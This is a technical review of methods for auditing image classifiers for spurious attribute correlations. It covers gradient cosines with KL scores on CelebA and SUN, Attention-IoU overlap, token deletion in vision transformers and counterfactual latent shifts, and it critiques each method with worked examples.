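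*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) shows that gradients can highlight an uninformative part of an image when the informative part changes position between images. Each image stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 and an uninformative square pattern, with the digit placed at random in the top or bottom half. Networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of the predictions, yet the gradients highlighted both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

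Their explanation is that the gradient on one image also marks places where useful features appear in other images. They proved that this can happen in a very wide network with one hidden layer, where the gradient is equally large at every position the digit could occupy. They studied gradients with respect to pixels, but the same problem may affect gradients with respect to the first layer, which is only one step from the pixels.

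The result supports using the method on cropped faces and is evidence against using it on scenes. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to 24 attributes from the SUN database. In these images, vegetation can appear anywhere and an attribute such as "dry" has no obvious location, so a single mask for all images can capture much less.

### Two attributes in the same place

Lipstick and smiling both concern the mouth, so position cannot separate them, but the filters might. In the AlexNet that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on ImageNet, half of the first-layer filters were largely specific to colour and half largely ignored it. Suppose one colour unit and one edge unit respond to the mouth. If their weights are (0.8, 0.1) for lipstick and (0.1, 0.8) for smiling, the cosine similarity between the two weight vectors is only about 0.25.

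If the lipstick score also used the outline of the lips, with weights of (0.6, 0.5), the cosine would rise to 0.73. This could be a fault, because a smile might then raise the lipstick score. But later layers could also combine the outline with different features to recognise the sharp border of painted lips and the curve of a smile separately. The first-layer cosine is high in both cases. Zhang and colleagues do not report a separate test of attributes that share a location, so a high cosine for such a pair is weaker evidence of a fault than a high cosine for smiling and black hair.

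### Gradients that change between similar images

Gradients can also differ sharply between images that look the same. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added a faint random pattern to a photograph in small steps. At every step, the picture looked the same to a person and the network classified it correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

Gradients are less stable in layers further from the output, at least before training. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) proved that in a plain ReLU network with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ for a unit L layers below the output. AlexNet has seven layers above its first, which would give a correlation of 1/128, compared with 1/8 for the fifth convolutional layer. The proof covers only fully connected layers, and Balduzzi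 and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. Still, it suggests that AlexNet's first layer, which has the best localisation, may also have the least stable gradients.

The cosine may be steadier than the gradients. Two attributes in one network share every layer except the last, so their gradients pass through the same ReLUs and much of the variation affects both alike. However, variation that is independent between the two attributes shrinks the cosine. If this independent variation is as large as the stable part of each gradient, a cosine of 0.75 falls to about 0.38. Using more images does not help, because the cosine shrinks on each one.

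Averaging the gradients before taking the cosine would help. Smilkov and colleagues averaged gradients over about 50 copies of an image, each with random noise added, and judged by eye that their heat maps became clearer. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 copies for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues do not smooth their gradients this way. They hold that the weights are robust to most small changes in an image, but report no measurement of this robustness.

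### Relations the cosine misses or invents

The cosine also depends on the scale of each unit. Suppose the eye unit in the faulty network produced activations twice as large, and later layers used weights half as large to compensate. The predictions would not change, but the two weight vectors would become (0.4, 0.35, 0) and (0, 0.35, 0.4), and their cosine would fall from 0.75 to 0.43. Ross and colleagues recommend first putting all inputs on a common scale, a step that Zhang and colleagues do not describe.

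Two predictions can be related even when the cosine between their gradients is zero, because real images make a network's activations vary in far fewer ways than they could. For example, if two units have weights of (1, 1) for one attribute and (1, −1) for another, the cosine is zero, but the two scores still rise and fall together if the second unit hardly varies between real photographs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that models with perpendicular gradients can make identical predictions on every natural image, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point. Ross and colleagues suggest comparing gradients only along the directions in which real data vary, but another model would first have to learn those directions.

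Comparing gradients can also produce the opposite error, an apparent relation between unrelated attributes. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) proves that the best classifiers for two independent factors need not have perpendicular gradients. For example, suppose one measurement records the first factor minus the second, and another records the second alone. A linear classifier recovers the first factor by adding the measurements, with weights (1, 1), and the second with weights (0, 1). These weights are the classifiers' gradients, and their cosine similarity is 0.71 even though the factors are independent.

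### Deeper networks and transformers

The weighted sum also applies to many deeper convolutional networks. ResNets, for example, add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, and Mehri and colleagues show that the formula stays exact with these shortcuts. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, combining shortcuts with normalisation makes the correlation between gradients fall much more slowly with depth L, roughly as 1/√L.

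Transformers, now widely used in image recognition, are harder to analyze this way because they multiply activations by one another in their attention layers and divide them by their standard deviation in LayerNorm. Mehri and colleagues prove that when a network multiplies two parts whose gradient terms each add up to that part's output, the gradient terms of the product add up to twice its output. For LayerNorm, the sum of the gradient terms, νᵀx, is almost zero.

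The formula would still balance, because β is defined as the remainder and would absorb the difference. But the mask would not work, because if a layer reaches the output only through a LayerNorm, its contributions cancel almost completely. A mask that drops every unit would then have almost no error and incur no penalty, and it would leave no weights to compare.

Mehri and colleagues' remedy is to treat attention weights and divisors as constants when computing gradients. They tested it on heat maps, using a score that is higher when hiding the regions rated most influential reduces accuracy more. For one gradient method on a standard vision transformer, the average score over four datasets rose from 48.1 to 62.8, compared with 26.9 for a random ranking. They did not test the remedy on relations between attributes.

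Zhang and Zhu restate the extraction method in their survey but add no experiments. The method appears to have no public code and no published replication on a current convolutional or transformer network.

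## Comparing learned relations with labelled ones

The cosines show which attributes a network treats as related, but not which of those relations are faults. To find the faults, Zhang and colleagues labelled pairs of attributes with the relation they expected, then scored each pair by how far its cosines were from those typical of its label.

### Which pairs get a label

The labels form a graph, with a point for each attribute and a line for each labelled pair. The CelebA graph uses five labels, from "definitely positive" to "definitely negative". "Definitely negative" means two attributes exclude each other, like black hair and blond hair. "Probably" means a relation usually holds. For example, Zhang and colleagues expect a person with heavy make-up to be "attractive".

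The paper reports 18 pairs labelled "probably positive", 549 "not related", 21 "probably negative" and 9 "definitely negative", but gives no count for "definitely positive". These 597 pairs are about three quarters of the 780 possible pairs. Over 90% of them are "not related", which suits a search for faults like the lipstick one, where a network links attributes that should be unrelated.

The graph does not have to include every pair of attributes. Zhang and colleagues labelled only the relations they trusted, and they advise ignoring a pair when neither "positive" nor "not related" seems safe, as may be the case with neckties and moustaches. A wrong label can make correct behaviour look like a fault, which is worse than leaving the pair unchecked.

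For the SUN database, they chose the 24 attributes that came closest to appearing in half the images. Of the 276 possible pairs, they labelled 83 positive and 63 negative. They had no "not related" label for scenes, so the method could not flag a link between two scene attributes that should be unrelated.

### From a label to a score

People can judge that two attributes should be positively related, but not whether their cosine should be 0.3 or 0.8. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the expected values from the network itself. For each label, they compute the mean and variance of the cosines over all pairs with that label, and use the normal distribution with these parameters as the expected distribution P for each pair. This assumes that the network has learned most pairs well, so that the faulty ones stand out.

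On CelebA, the means of the five categories followed the expected order, from definitely positive down to definitely negative. The calculation does not force this order, so the result is some evidence that the cosines reflect relations people recognise.

The learned distribution Q consists of the pair's own cosines over the training images. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

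KL(P‖Q) = ∫ P(c) ln [P(c) / Q(c)] dc

Here c ranges over the possible cosines, from −1 to 1. The score is zero if P and Q are identical, and it rises when few images have cosines that are likely under P. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ, the score reduces to a formula listed in *Statistical exponential families* (2009):

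KL(P‖Q) = (μ_Q − μ_P)² / (2σ²)

If unrelated pairs have a mean cosine of 0 and σ is 0.1, a pair with a learned mean of 0.1 scores 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 nats. A pair with a learned mean of 0.3 is three times as far from 0 and scores nine times as much, 0.09 / 0.02 = 4.5 nats.

An attribute's score is the average score of its labelled pairs, about 30 for a CelebA attribute. Zhang and colleagues point out that one wrong label therefore hardly affects the result. Averaging also hides a single real fault, since a pair that scores 4.5 nats adds only 0.15 nats to an average over 30 pairs. Attribute scores are better for finding attributes with many unexpected relations, but isolated faults are easier to find from pair scores.

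### Telling blind spots from failure modes

Zhang and colleagues use a pair's mean cosine and the mean for its label to identify the kind of mismatch, since a high score alone does not show this. If the two means differ by more than 0.2, the pair is a blind spot when its own mean lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and a failure mode otherwise.

Suppose "probably positive" pairs average 0.35, while "attractive" and "wearing earrings" average 0.1. The difference is 0.25 and the learned relation is weak, so the pair is a blind spot. Now suppose unrelated pairs average 0, while "smiling" and "black hair" average 0.3. The network has learned a relation that people did not expect, so the pair is a failure mode.

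The method next predicts which images the network will get wrong. If the network wrongly associates smiling with black hair, the candidates are smiling people without black hair and unsmiling people with it. The method selects whichever combination has fewer training images. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) reports that 48% of CelebA images are labelled "smiling" and 24% "black hair". If the two were independent, 37% of images would show smiling people without black hair and 12% would show unsmiling people with it, so the method would predict errors on unsmiling people with black hair.

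If the mean cosine were −0.3 instead, the candidates would be people with both attributes (11%) and people with neither (40%), and the method would select people with both.

The fixed threshold of 0.2 can misclassify some pairs. If "probably positive" pairs averaged only 0.15, a pair with a mean of zero would not count as a blind spot, even though the network had learned no relation. If they averaged 0.7, a pair with a mean of 0.4 would count as a failure mode, even though the network had learned the expected relation more weakly. Zhang and colleagues do not report the category means, so it is unclear how often such cases arose.

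### Low error with a large mismatch

In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one AlexNet on CelebA and another on SUN, then scored every attribute. The four CelebA attributes with the largest mismatch were "attractive", "wearing lipstick", "heavy makeup" and "double chin". Since "wearing lipstick" and "double chin" had below-average error rates (8.1% and 4.5%), Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low error rate does not guarantee that a network has learned an attribute properly.

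The lipstick attribute supports this conclusion well. According to Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 47% of the faces have the label, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would be wrong 47% of the time. An error rate of 8.1% therefore requires information from the image. Their own network, a ResNet-50 trained on the same 40 attributes, also seemed to get much of that information from outside the mouth region. When it predicted lipstick, 41% of the attention map fell on that region, compared with 56% when it predicted a smile.

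Double chin is a weaker example. Only 4.7% of the faces have the label, so always answering "no" would give an error rate of 4.7%, almost the same as the ResNet-50's 4.5%. The network missed 48% of double chins and wrongly detected one in 1.4% of the other faces. Calculating separate error rates for faces with and without a double chin would have revealed this problem without examining the network's internals.

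When Zhang, Bieri and Günther gave more weight to the rarer label in training, the network missed only 6% of double chins, but false alarms rose to 14%. Because most faces have no double chin, its overall error rate went up even though it was much better at recognising double chins.

The rarity of double chins may also distort the mismatch score. The cosines for a pair of attributes come from images with at least one of the two. If double chins and smiles were independent, only about 9% of those images would show a double chin, and the rest would show smiling people without one. Zhang, Bieri and Günther found that when their ordinarily trained network predicted that a rare attribute was absent, it relied almost entirely on the corners of the image or on a built-in constant. Gradients from such images may therefore reveal little about how a network recognises double chins. But their evidence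 comes from a late layer of a different network, so it does not prove that the AlexNet's first-layer gradients had this problem.

### Training on deliberately skewed images

The second experiment tested whether the score responds to a known skew. Zhang and colleagues picked 10 pairs of attributes at random from each dataset. For each pair, they deleted a share τ of the training images that had one attribute without the other. They trained 70 networks, with τ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on CelebA, and at 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on SUN.

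The pair's score was large at τ = 1 and usually fell as images were put back. The scores at lower τ are more informative, because at τ = 1 the two attributes have identical labels on every remaining image. Training then does not reward the network for telling them apart, so any reasonable measure should show that they are related.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the mismatch was not proportional to the skew. Part of this follows from the arithmetic. For two independent attributes that each appear in half the images, deleting a share τ of the opposite-label images produces a label correlation of

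τ / (2 − τ)

This gives 0.14, 0.33, 0.60 and 1 for the four CelebA settings, so even the correlation in the labels is not proportional to τ. The KL score also grows with the square of the shift in the mean if the spread stays the same. The score would therefore rise out of proportion to τ even for a network that reproduced the label correlations exactly.

Differences between pairs at the same τ are better evidence. For example, a small skew had a much larger effect on "heavy makeup" and "pointy nose" than on "male" and "oval face". Noisy labels probably do not explain this difference, because both pairs include an attribute that people cannot label consistently. When Wu and colleagues had two people label the same 1,000 CelebA faces, they disagreed on "pointy nose" for 490 and on "oval face" for 466, which is close to chance. But the pairs may have differed in their label correlation before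 any images were deleted, and τ does not account for that.

Only one network was trained for each pair and setting, so some of the differences could come from random variation between training runs. The deletions only made two attributes occur together more often, so the experiment doesn't show how well the score detects a spurious negative relation.

### The blind spots found

In the third experiment, a search for individual faults, the method found five blind spots on CelebA. The network had no positive relation between "attractive" and earrings, neckties or necklaces, and no negative relation between "chubby" and "oval face" or between "bangs" and "wearing hat".

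For neckties, the expectation may be wrong for this dataset. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports that 68% of CelebA training images without the label "male" have the label "attractive", compared with 28% of images with the label "male". Mostly men wear neckties, so people in neckties probably have the label "attractive" less often than average. The network would then have been unlikely to learn a positive relation from these images.

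The labels "attractive" and "wearing necklace", by contrast, are probably positively correlated, since *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) notes that most CelebA images with a necklace show women. But a network that recognises necklaces by the neck and attractiveness by the face would use different first-layer units for them, and their cosine would be near zero. The blind spot could then be a sign that the network uses the relevant part of the image for each attribute.

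For SUN, Zhang and colleagues list the ten blind spots with the highest scores, including these seven:

| Attributes | Expected relation | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Foliage and man-made | Negative | 1.05 |
| Leaves and man-made | Negative | 1.05 |
| Trees and mostly vertical components | Negative | 1.02 |
| Cloth and matte | Positive | 0.98 |
| Dry and enclosed area | Negative | 0.79 |
| Dry and open area | Positive | 0.78 |
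| Metal and man-made | Positive | 0.77 |

The ten entries amount to fewer than ten separate findings, because five pair foliage, leaves or trees with either "man-made" or "mostly vertical components", and another three involve "dry".

The scores are also modest. If P and Q had the same spread, a score of 1.05 nats would put the learned mean only 1.4 standard deviations from the expected one. Because a blind spot also requires a difference of more than 0.2, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.14. Cosines for scene attributes with the same label must vary a good deal, so the standard for each label is loose.

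Zhang and colleagues suggest using blind spots to decide which new images to collect. For "man-made" and "vegetation", these would be images that show one without the other. They did not test whether blind spots cause errors or whether such images would remove them.

### Predicting where accuracy drops

Zhang and colleagues tested each predicted failure mode, such as black hair without a smile, by comparing two averages on test images. The first was the ordinary accuracy, which averages the accuracy for "black hair" on all people with black hair and the accuracy for "smiling" on all unsmiling people. The second was the average accuracy for the same two attributes on unsmiling people with black hair. The drop in accuracy is the first average minus the second.

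The baseline for comparison uses only the labels. For each pair of attributes, it predicts failure on the combination with the fewest training images. It ranks the pairs by entropy, a measure of how evenly images are spread over the combinations, leaving out images with neither attribute.

| Failure modes tested | Drop, Zhang and colleagues' method (points) | Drop, entropy baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
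| CelebA, top 5 | 33.6 | 13.7 |
| CelebA, top 10 | 25.9 | 10.4 |
| CelebA, top 15 | 20.1 | 11.1 |
| CelebA, top 20 | 20.4 | 10.7 |
| CelebA, top 25 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| SUN, top 40 | 29.7 | 27.5 |
| SUN, top 50 | 26.9 | 23.7 |

The CelebA result is the strongest evidence for the method. On the top five failure modes, average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 40.2%, which is worse than guessing. The method's advantage over the baseline was about 20 points for the top 5 and 9 points for the top 25.

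Each CelebA row gives the average drop over all the failure modes up to that point in the ranking. Multiplying each average by the number of failure modes it covers, subtracting the previous total and dividing by five gives the average drop for each successive group of five. From the highest-ranked group to the lowest, these drops are about 34, 18, 9, 21 and 8 points for the method, and 14, 7, 12, 10 and −1 for the baseline. The method's five highest-scoring failure modes were clearly serious, but below them a higher score did not reliably mean a larger drop. For the failure modes ranked 11 to 15, the baseline did better.

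On SUN, the method's advantage is only two to three points, and it depends on measuring failure by the drop from ordinary accuracy. The baseline was slightly better at finding the images on which the network does worst, since accuracy was 35.9% on its top 40 failure modes and 39.0% on the method's. The method still shows the larger drop because ordinary accuracy was higher for the attributes it selected.

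The SUN lists also cover a much larger share of the labelled pairs. A list of 40 failure modes covers 27% of the 146 pairs on SUN, while a list of 25 covers only 4% of the 597 on CelebA. A good ranking can make less difference when the list includes more of the pairs, and Zhang and colleagues report no shorter lists for SUN.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the method uses both the network's internals and people's judgements about which attributes should be related, while the baseline uses neither. Some of the advantage on CelebA could therefore come from the human labels alone. A stricter baseline would compare these human relation labels with the label correlations in the dataset, which requires no gradients. It is also unclear whether the "top" entropies are the highest or the lowest. The highest would belong to the pairs with the most evenly spread images, where one would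 least expect a skew to cause errors.

Zhang and colleagues argue that label counts cannot be enough, because the effect of a skew depends on how the network recognises each attribute. Suppose most people in hats are smiling, and half of those without hats are. If the network recognises hats by features common to people who wear them, smiling could become one of those features. If it relies mainly on features common to hatless people, such as visible hair, the skew among hat wearers would matter little. The label counts are the same in both cases. This is a good reason to look inside the network, but the experiment did not isolate how much doing so contributed.

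### A standard fitted to the audited network

The expected distribution comes from the same network as the cosines under audit, so the method finds pairs that are unusual for that network. A fault that affects most pairs also shifts the expected distribution, so the method can miss it. If every "not related" pair had a mean cosine of 0.3, for example because the network used the same part of the face for every attribute, the expected mean would also be 0.3 and no pair would stand out. Checking whether the mean for unrelated pairs is near zero would reveal this, but Zhang and colleagues report only the order of the means.

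A more limited fault blurs the standard. Suppose that a fifth of the unrelated pairs have a mean of 0.5, the rest have a mean of 0, and the cosines of each pair have a standard deviation of 0.1. Pooling them gives an expected distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.22. To score the pairs, we need the general formula for two normal distributions, as given in *Diffusion Models* (2025):

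KL(P‖Q) = ½ [σ_P²/σ_Q² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²/σ_Q² − 1 + ln(σ_Q²/σ_P²)]

The faulty pairs score 9.2 nats, compared with 12.5 under a standard based only on the good pairs. The good pairs score 1.7 instead of zero. The faulty pairs still rank first, but an attribute's average score now includes a penalty for pairs that the network has learned well.

Zhang and colleagues defend their approach by assuming that the network has learned most pairs well. Their SUN results cast some doubt on this assumption. They tested 50 failure modes and listed 10 blind spots, and under their thresholds no pair can be both. If they applied the thresholds throughout, at least 60 of the 146 labelled pairs (41%) differed from their category's mean by more than 0.2.

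A faulty pair shifts the expected mean more in a small category. "Definitely negative" has only nine pairs, so if each counts equally, each contributes a ninth of the mean it is compared with. If eight pairs had a mean of −0.6 and the ninth had a mean of 0, the expected mean would be −0.53. The ninth pair would still stand out, but two or three faulty pairs would shift the expected mean much further. Leaving each pair out of its own expected mean would help, as would taking the expected mean from a separate network trained on more balanced data.

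### What the divergence rewards and misses

Two distributions with the same mean can also have a high score under the general formula. If P has a standard deviation of 0.2 and Q has one of 0.1, the score is 0.81 nats, higher than six of the ten SUN blind spots. P may often be wider than Q, because it can include differences between pairs as well as between images. A pair whose cosines are unusually consistent would then score worse than one whose cosines vary as much as the pooled ones. The 0.2 rule stops such a pair from counting as a blind spot or failure mode, but the penalty remains in the attribute scores.

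The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(P‖Q) averages over the cosines that people's labels make likely, so it can stay low when a fault affects only some images. If half of a pair's cosines follow the expected distribution and the other half cluster around 0.6, far outside it, then Q is half as high as P wherever P is large, and the score is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Moving the second half further away would not raise the score. If the fault affected a tenth of the images, the score would be only about 0.11 nats. This is a weakness because spurious features may well matter on some images and not others.

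Values of Q close to zero cause another problem. In the earlier example with a learned mean of 0.3, the expected distribution places 2.3% of cosines below −0.2, but fewer than one image in three million would have a cosine that low. CelebA has about 200,000 images, so a histogram of the cosines would probably be empty there. Dividing by zero would then make the score infinite instead of 4.5.

*Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) proves that no estimator is reliable for every possible pair of distributions, however many samples it uses, because very rare values in Q can contribute so much to the result. It also shows that adding a small constant to every bar of Q's histogram works with enough samples if the ratio of P to Q has a known limit. But the scores would be least reliable for the worst faults, where P and Q hardly overlap, because they would depend heavily on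 the constant. Making the constant ten times smaller can raise the score by as much as 2.3 nats.

Zhang and colleagues do not state how they estimated Q. The highest score they list for a blind spot is 1.05 nats, so there is no sign that empty regions dominated those results. They say that averaging over all training images makes the scores robust to noise in individual images. This is reasonable for ordinary noise, but averaging does not fill the empty regions. They also describe the normal distribution as a simplification that users can replace with something more complex. A measure that is always finite would avoid the infinite scores. One such measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares P and Q with their average instead of with each other.

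### Auditing without test images

The method needs the training images and their labels, both to choose the images for each pair and to find the rarer combination. It also needs access to the network's internals, but it doesn't need test images.

A developer who has all of this before training could hold back some of the labelled images and measure accuracy on every combination of two attributes. If enough of the held-back images showed the rare combinations, this test would find those with high error without using cosines or expected relations. It would not explain the errors, and it can't be used on a network that has already been trained on all the images.

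The method has a clearer advantage when a combination is missing from the training data, as in the networks trained with τ = 1. Held-out images from the same source would also lack it, so accuracy on them could not reveal the fault, but the learned relation still could. The test of predicted failure modes did not cover this situation, because measuring a drop in accuracy requires test images that show the combination.

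## Relations measured on images: attention maps and counterfactuals

Zhang and colleagues computed their cosines from a layer that detects little more than edges and patches of colour. Later researchers have measured learned relations on the image itself. Some check whether the classifier uses the same regions of an image to predict two attributes. Others alter the image until the score for one attribute drops, then see which other scores change with it.

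### How far two attention maps overlap

Serianni and colleagues compare regions with a measure they call Attention-IoU. Its attention maps come from the method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to recognisable parts of objects and the feature maps still record where each part is. It gives each feature map a weight, which is the gradient of the attribute's score averaged over all positions in that map. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

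attention map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is its weight. The result is coarse: in VGG, a common convolutional network, it has 14 × 14 cells, each corresponding to 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image.

Standard Grad-CAM shows only the evidence that an attribute is present. A CelebA classifier can also predict that an attribute is absent, by giving it a score below zero, so Serianni and colleagues take the gradient of the score's absolute value. The map then shows the evidence for the network's prediction in either case.

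To compare two maps M₁ and M₂, they rescale each so that its cells add up to 1, then compute

overlap = Σ M₁M₂ / Σ [(M₁ + M₂) / 2]²

Both sums run over all cells. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no cell in common score 0.

Suppose a face has only three regions (mouth, eyes and hair), and the map for "male" spreads over them as (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). A lipstick map that mostly covers the mouth, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), has an overlap of 0.24 / 0.38, or 0.63. A lipstick map of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) has an overlap of 0.37 / 0.375, or 0.99. Even the first lipstick map, which sensibly focuses on the mouth, has an overlap well above zero, so a score is hard to interpret without comparing it with those of other pairs. In the CelebA classifiers, the overlap with "male" ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick.

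These figures are heatmap scores, which average the overlap between two attributes' maps over many images. The mask score instead compares one attribute's map with a region that people have outlined, such as the mouth. People therefore have to decide only that the evidence for lipstick should be on the mouth, not whether lipstick and gender should be related.

Serianni and colleagues took their outlines from CelebAMask-HQ, which marks 19 parts of the face on 30,000 CelebA images, and trained their classifiers on the same set. Only 17 of the 40 attributes correspond directly to an outlined part, since an attribute such as "heavy makeup" has no single location on the face.

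On Waterbirds, the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42 as the share of matching backgrounds in training rose from 50% to 100%. Worst-group accuracy also fell over this range, but by about three quarters, compared with about two fifths for the score. The match is therefore looser than Serianni and colleagues suggest when they say the score almost exactly mirrors the proportional fall in accuracy. A different architecture, EfficientNetV2, gave a similar pattern.

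On CelebA, the mask score did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy. Lipstick, for example, had a fairly low mask score but a moderately high worst-group accuracy. One reason may be that Serianni and colleagues excluded groups smaller than 1% of the test set. This probably excluded men wearing lipstick, the group on which a classifier that infers lipstick from gender would fail.

### Relations that label counts do not explain

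Lipstick had the highest overlap with "male" of any attribute, and its predictions also had the strongest correlation with those for "male" (0.88, ignoring sign). Overlap has no sign, so it could be just as high if men were the ones who wore lipstick, whereas a cosine would change from negative to positive.

Splitting the images into groups can show when a network uses one attribute to predict another. In CelebA, nearly everyone with a moustache has the label "male", and about half of those without one do. The overlap between "moustache" and "male" was 0.94 on images without the label "male" and 0.82 to 0.84 on images with it. This is probably because the network can rule out a moustache on a woman's face from gender alone, but needs other evidence for a man's.

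Blond hair overlapped more with "male" than wavy hair did (0.72 against 0.65), although the two have similar correlations with that label. To find out why, Serianni and colleagues retrained the networks on subsets of equal size, changing the proportions of men and women with and without each hair attribute so that the label correlation ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. The overlap for wavy hair shrank as the correlation weakened (Kendall's τ = 0.785, where 1 is a perfectly consistent trend and 0 is none), but the overlap for blond hair showed almost no trend (τ = 0.007).

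They expect that methods that rebalance the data might work poorly on this correlation, since an unlabelled feature may tie blond hair to gender. Kirichenko and colleagues greatly improved worst-group accuracy by retraining the last layer on balanced groups, which is evidence against this prediction. Neither team measured both overlap and accuracy on the same network before and after rebalancing, but overlap may well stay high after most of the errors have gone.

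### Removing patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) deletes the tokens one at a time and records how far the predicted probability of the correct class falls. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so the method can leave a patch out instead of covering it with a grey or blurred square, which could itself change the prediction. The paper's networks divide each picture into 196 tokens, so one picture takes 197 runs, one with every token present and one for each deletion.

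Like the mask score, the test compares the evidence for a target with a region that people marked, here a box around the object. Kang and colleagues divide the largest fall from any token outside the box by the largest fall from any token inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. They also calculate the ratio using average falls.

Kang and colleagues applied the test to three networks with the same architecture but different training. They used ImageNet's validation images, leaving out 11,221 whose boxes covered nearly the whole picture. On images that all three networks classified correctly, the ratio of largest falls averaged 0.64 for the network trained on labels throughout. The other two had first learned from unlabelled images, and the ratio averaged 0.35 for the one that used the DINO method and 0.68 for the one that used MAE. On images that at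 least one network got wrong, all three averages were higher, at 0.83 to 0.94. Kang and colleagues also inspected high-scoring images and found networks that relied on watermarks, or on the people in sports pictures.

High ratios are harder to interpret when the object is small. Among correctly classified images, the classes with the highest average ratios were "space bar", "ping-pong ball" and "puck". A box around a space bar leaves out the rest of the keyboard, which most people would accept as evidence for the class. A small box also leaves many more tokens outside than inside, so the largest fall outside is more likely to be high by chance.

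The two versions of the ratio change in opposite directions as the boxes get larger. For the network trained on labels, the ratio of largest falls decreased from 0.88 for the smallest boxes to 0.51 for the largest, while the ratio of averages rose from 0.37 to 0.64. Kang and colleagues conclude that largest falls detect spurious correlations better when objects are small. But box size could also affect both ratios, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the scores against known spurious correlations.

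Deleting single tokens may also understate how much a network relies on the background. If it recognises a waterbird by the water, it can still use the other patches of water after one is removed.

### Different features in the same place

Attention maps and token tests show where the evidence is in an image, but not whether it is a shape, a colour or a texture. This limitation caused the false alarm for eyeglasses, whose attention maps overlapped strongly with those for "male".

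Serianni and colleagues tested whether the network used the same features for "male" and "eyeglasses" by training one set of networks only on people with glasses and another only on people without. They reasoned that if the two attributes depended on the same features, the map for "male" would still cover the eyes when everyone wore glasses. Instead, it mainly covered the mouth. They concluded that the original networks had judged gender from the eyes themselves, which glasses partly hide.

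This is plausible, because most people in the dataset wear no glasses and the original maps for "male" covered the eyes anyway. But the retraining test can't quite rule out the alternative. When everyone in the training set wears glasses, glasses carry no information about gender, so training doesn't encourage the network to use them as a cue, even if it otherwise would. A more direct test would remove the glasses from a picture and check whether the score for "male" changes.

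### Changing one attribute and watching the others

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment*, automate tests of this kind with counterfactual images. These are pictures altered to change a classifier's output for one attribute while remaining plausible. If removing the features behind "smiling" also lowers the score for "high cheekbones", the two classifiers probably share features.

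The method needs an autoencoder because following the gradient in the pixels themselves would produce scattered changes that are too faint to see but still change the score. The autoencoder's encoder E compresses a picture x into a list of numbers z, and its decoder D turns such a list back into a picture. A decoder trained on faces should produce only pictures that look like faces. The technique, called latent shift, comes from *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, a study of chest X-rays by Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021).

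The method encodes the picture and computes the gradient of the base classifier f_b, the one whose attribute it will remove, with respect to z. It then moves z against that gradient and decodes the result:

z_λ = z − λ ∂f_b(D(z)) / ∂z

The number λ sets how far to move. The search raises it step by step until the predicted probability has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. A fall of 0.6 should take the prediction below 0.5, where the classifier's answer changes. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari chose 0.6 because images that barely crossed 0.5 had sometimes changed too little to be useful.

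They run every other classifier on the altered picture. For another classifier f₁, the measure is

relative change = [f₁(D(z_λ)) − f₁(D(z))] / [f_b(D(z_λ)) − f_b(D(z))]

If the probability of "smiling" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and that of "high cheekbones" falls from 0.8 to 0.26, the relative change is 0.54 / 0.6, or 0.9. A value near 0 means the probability of "high cheekbones" hardly changed, and a negative value means it rose. Both differences use D(z), the decoder's copy of the image, as the baseline because copying alone can change the probabilities. In the X-ray study, copying lowered the predicted probability of a disease by 0.12 on average for images labeled with that disease.

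For small steps, relative change is closely related to the cosine of Zhang and colleagues. Let g_b and g₁ be the gradients of the two classifiers with respect to z. Moving z by −λg_b changes the base prediction by about −λ‖g_b‖² and the other prediction by about −λg_bᵀg₁, so

relative change ≈ g_bᵀg₁ / ‖g_b‖² = cos(g_b, g₁) × ‖g₁‖ / ‖g_b‖

The cosine now compares directions in z instead of in the first layer. This partly answers the objection that one should compare gradients only along directions in which real images vary, because an autoencoder roughly learns those directions. Because of the extra factor ‖g₁‖ / ‖g_b‖, the result depends on which of the two attributes one removes.

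The method needs gradients from the base classifier, so it can't audit a service that returns only scores, although Cohen and colleagues describe the classifiers as black boxes. It doesn't need the training data or the activations of any particular layer.

### Noses, smiles and lipstick

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to 40 CelebA classifiers that share all their layers except the last, averaging over 400 images for each attribute. The images came from CelebA-HQ, which contains 30,000 images according to the paper that introduced it, *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). Cohen and colleagues give its size as more than 200,000, which is roughly the size of the full CelebA.

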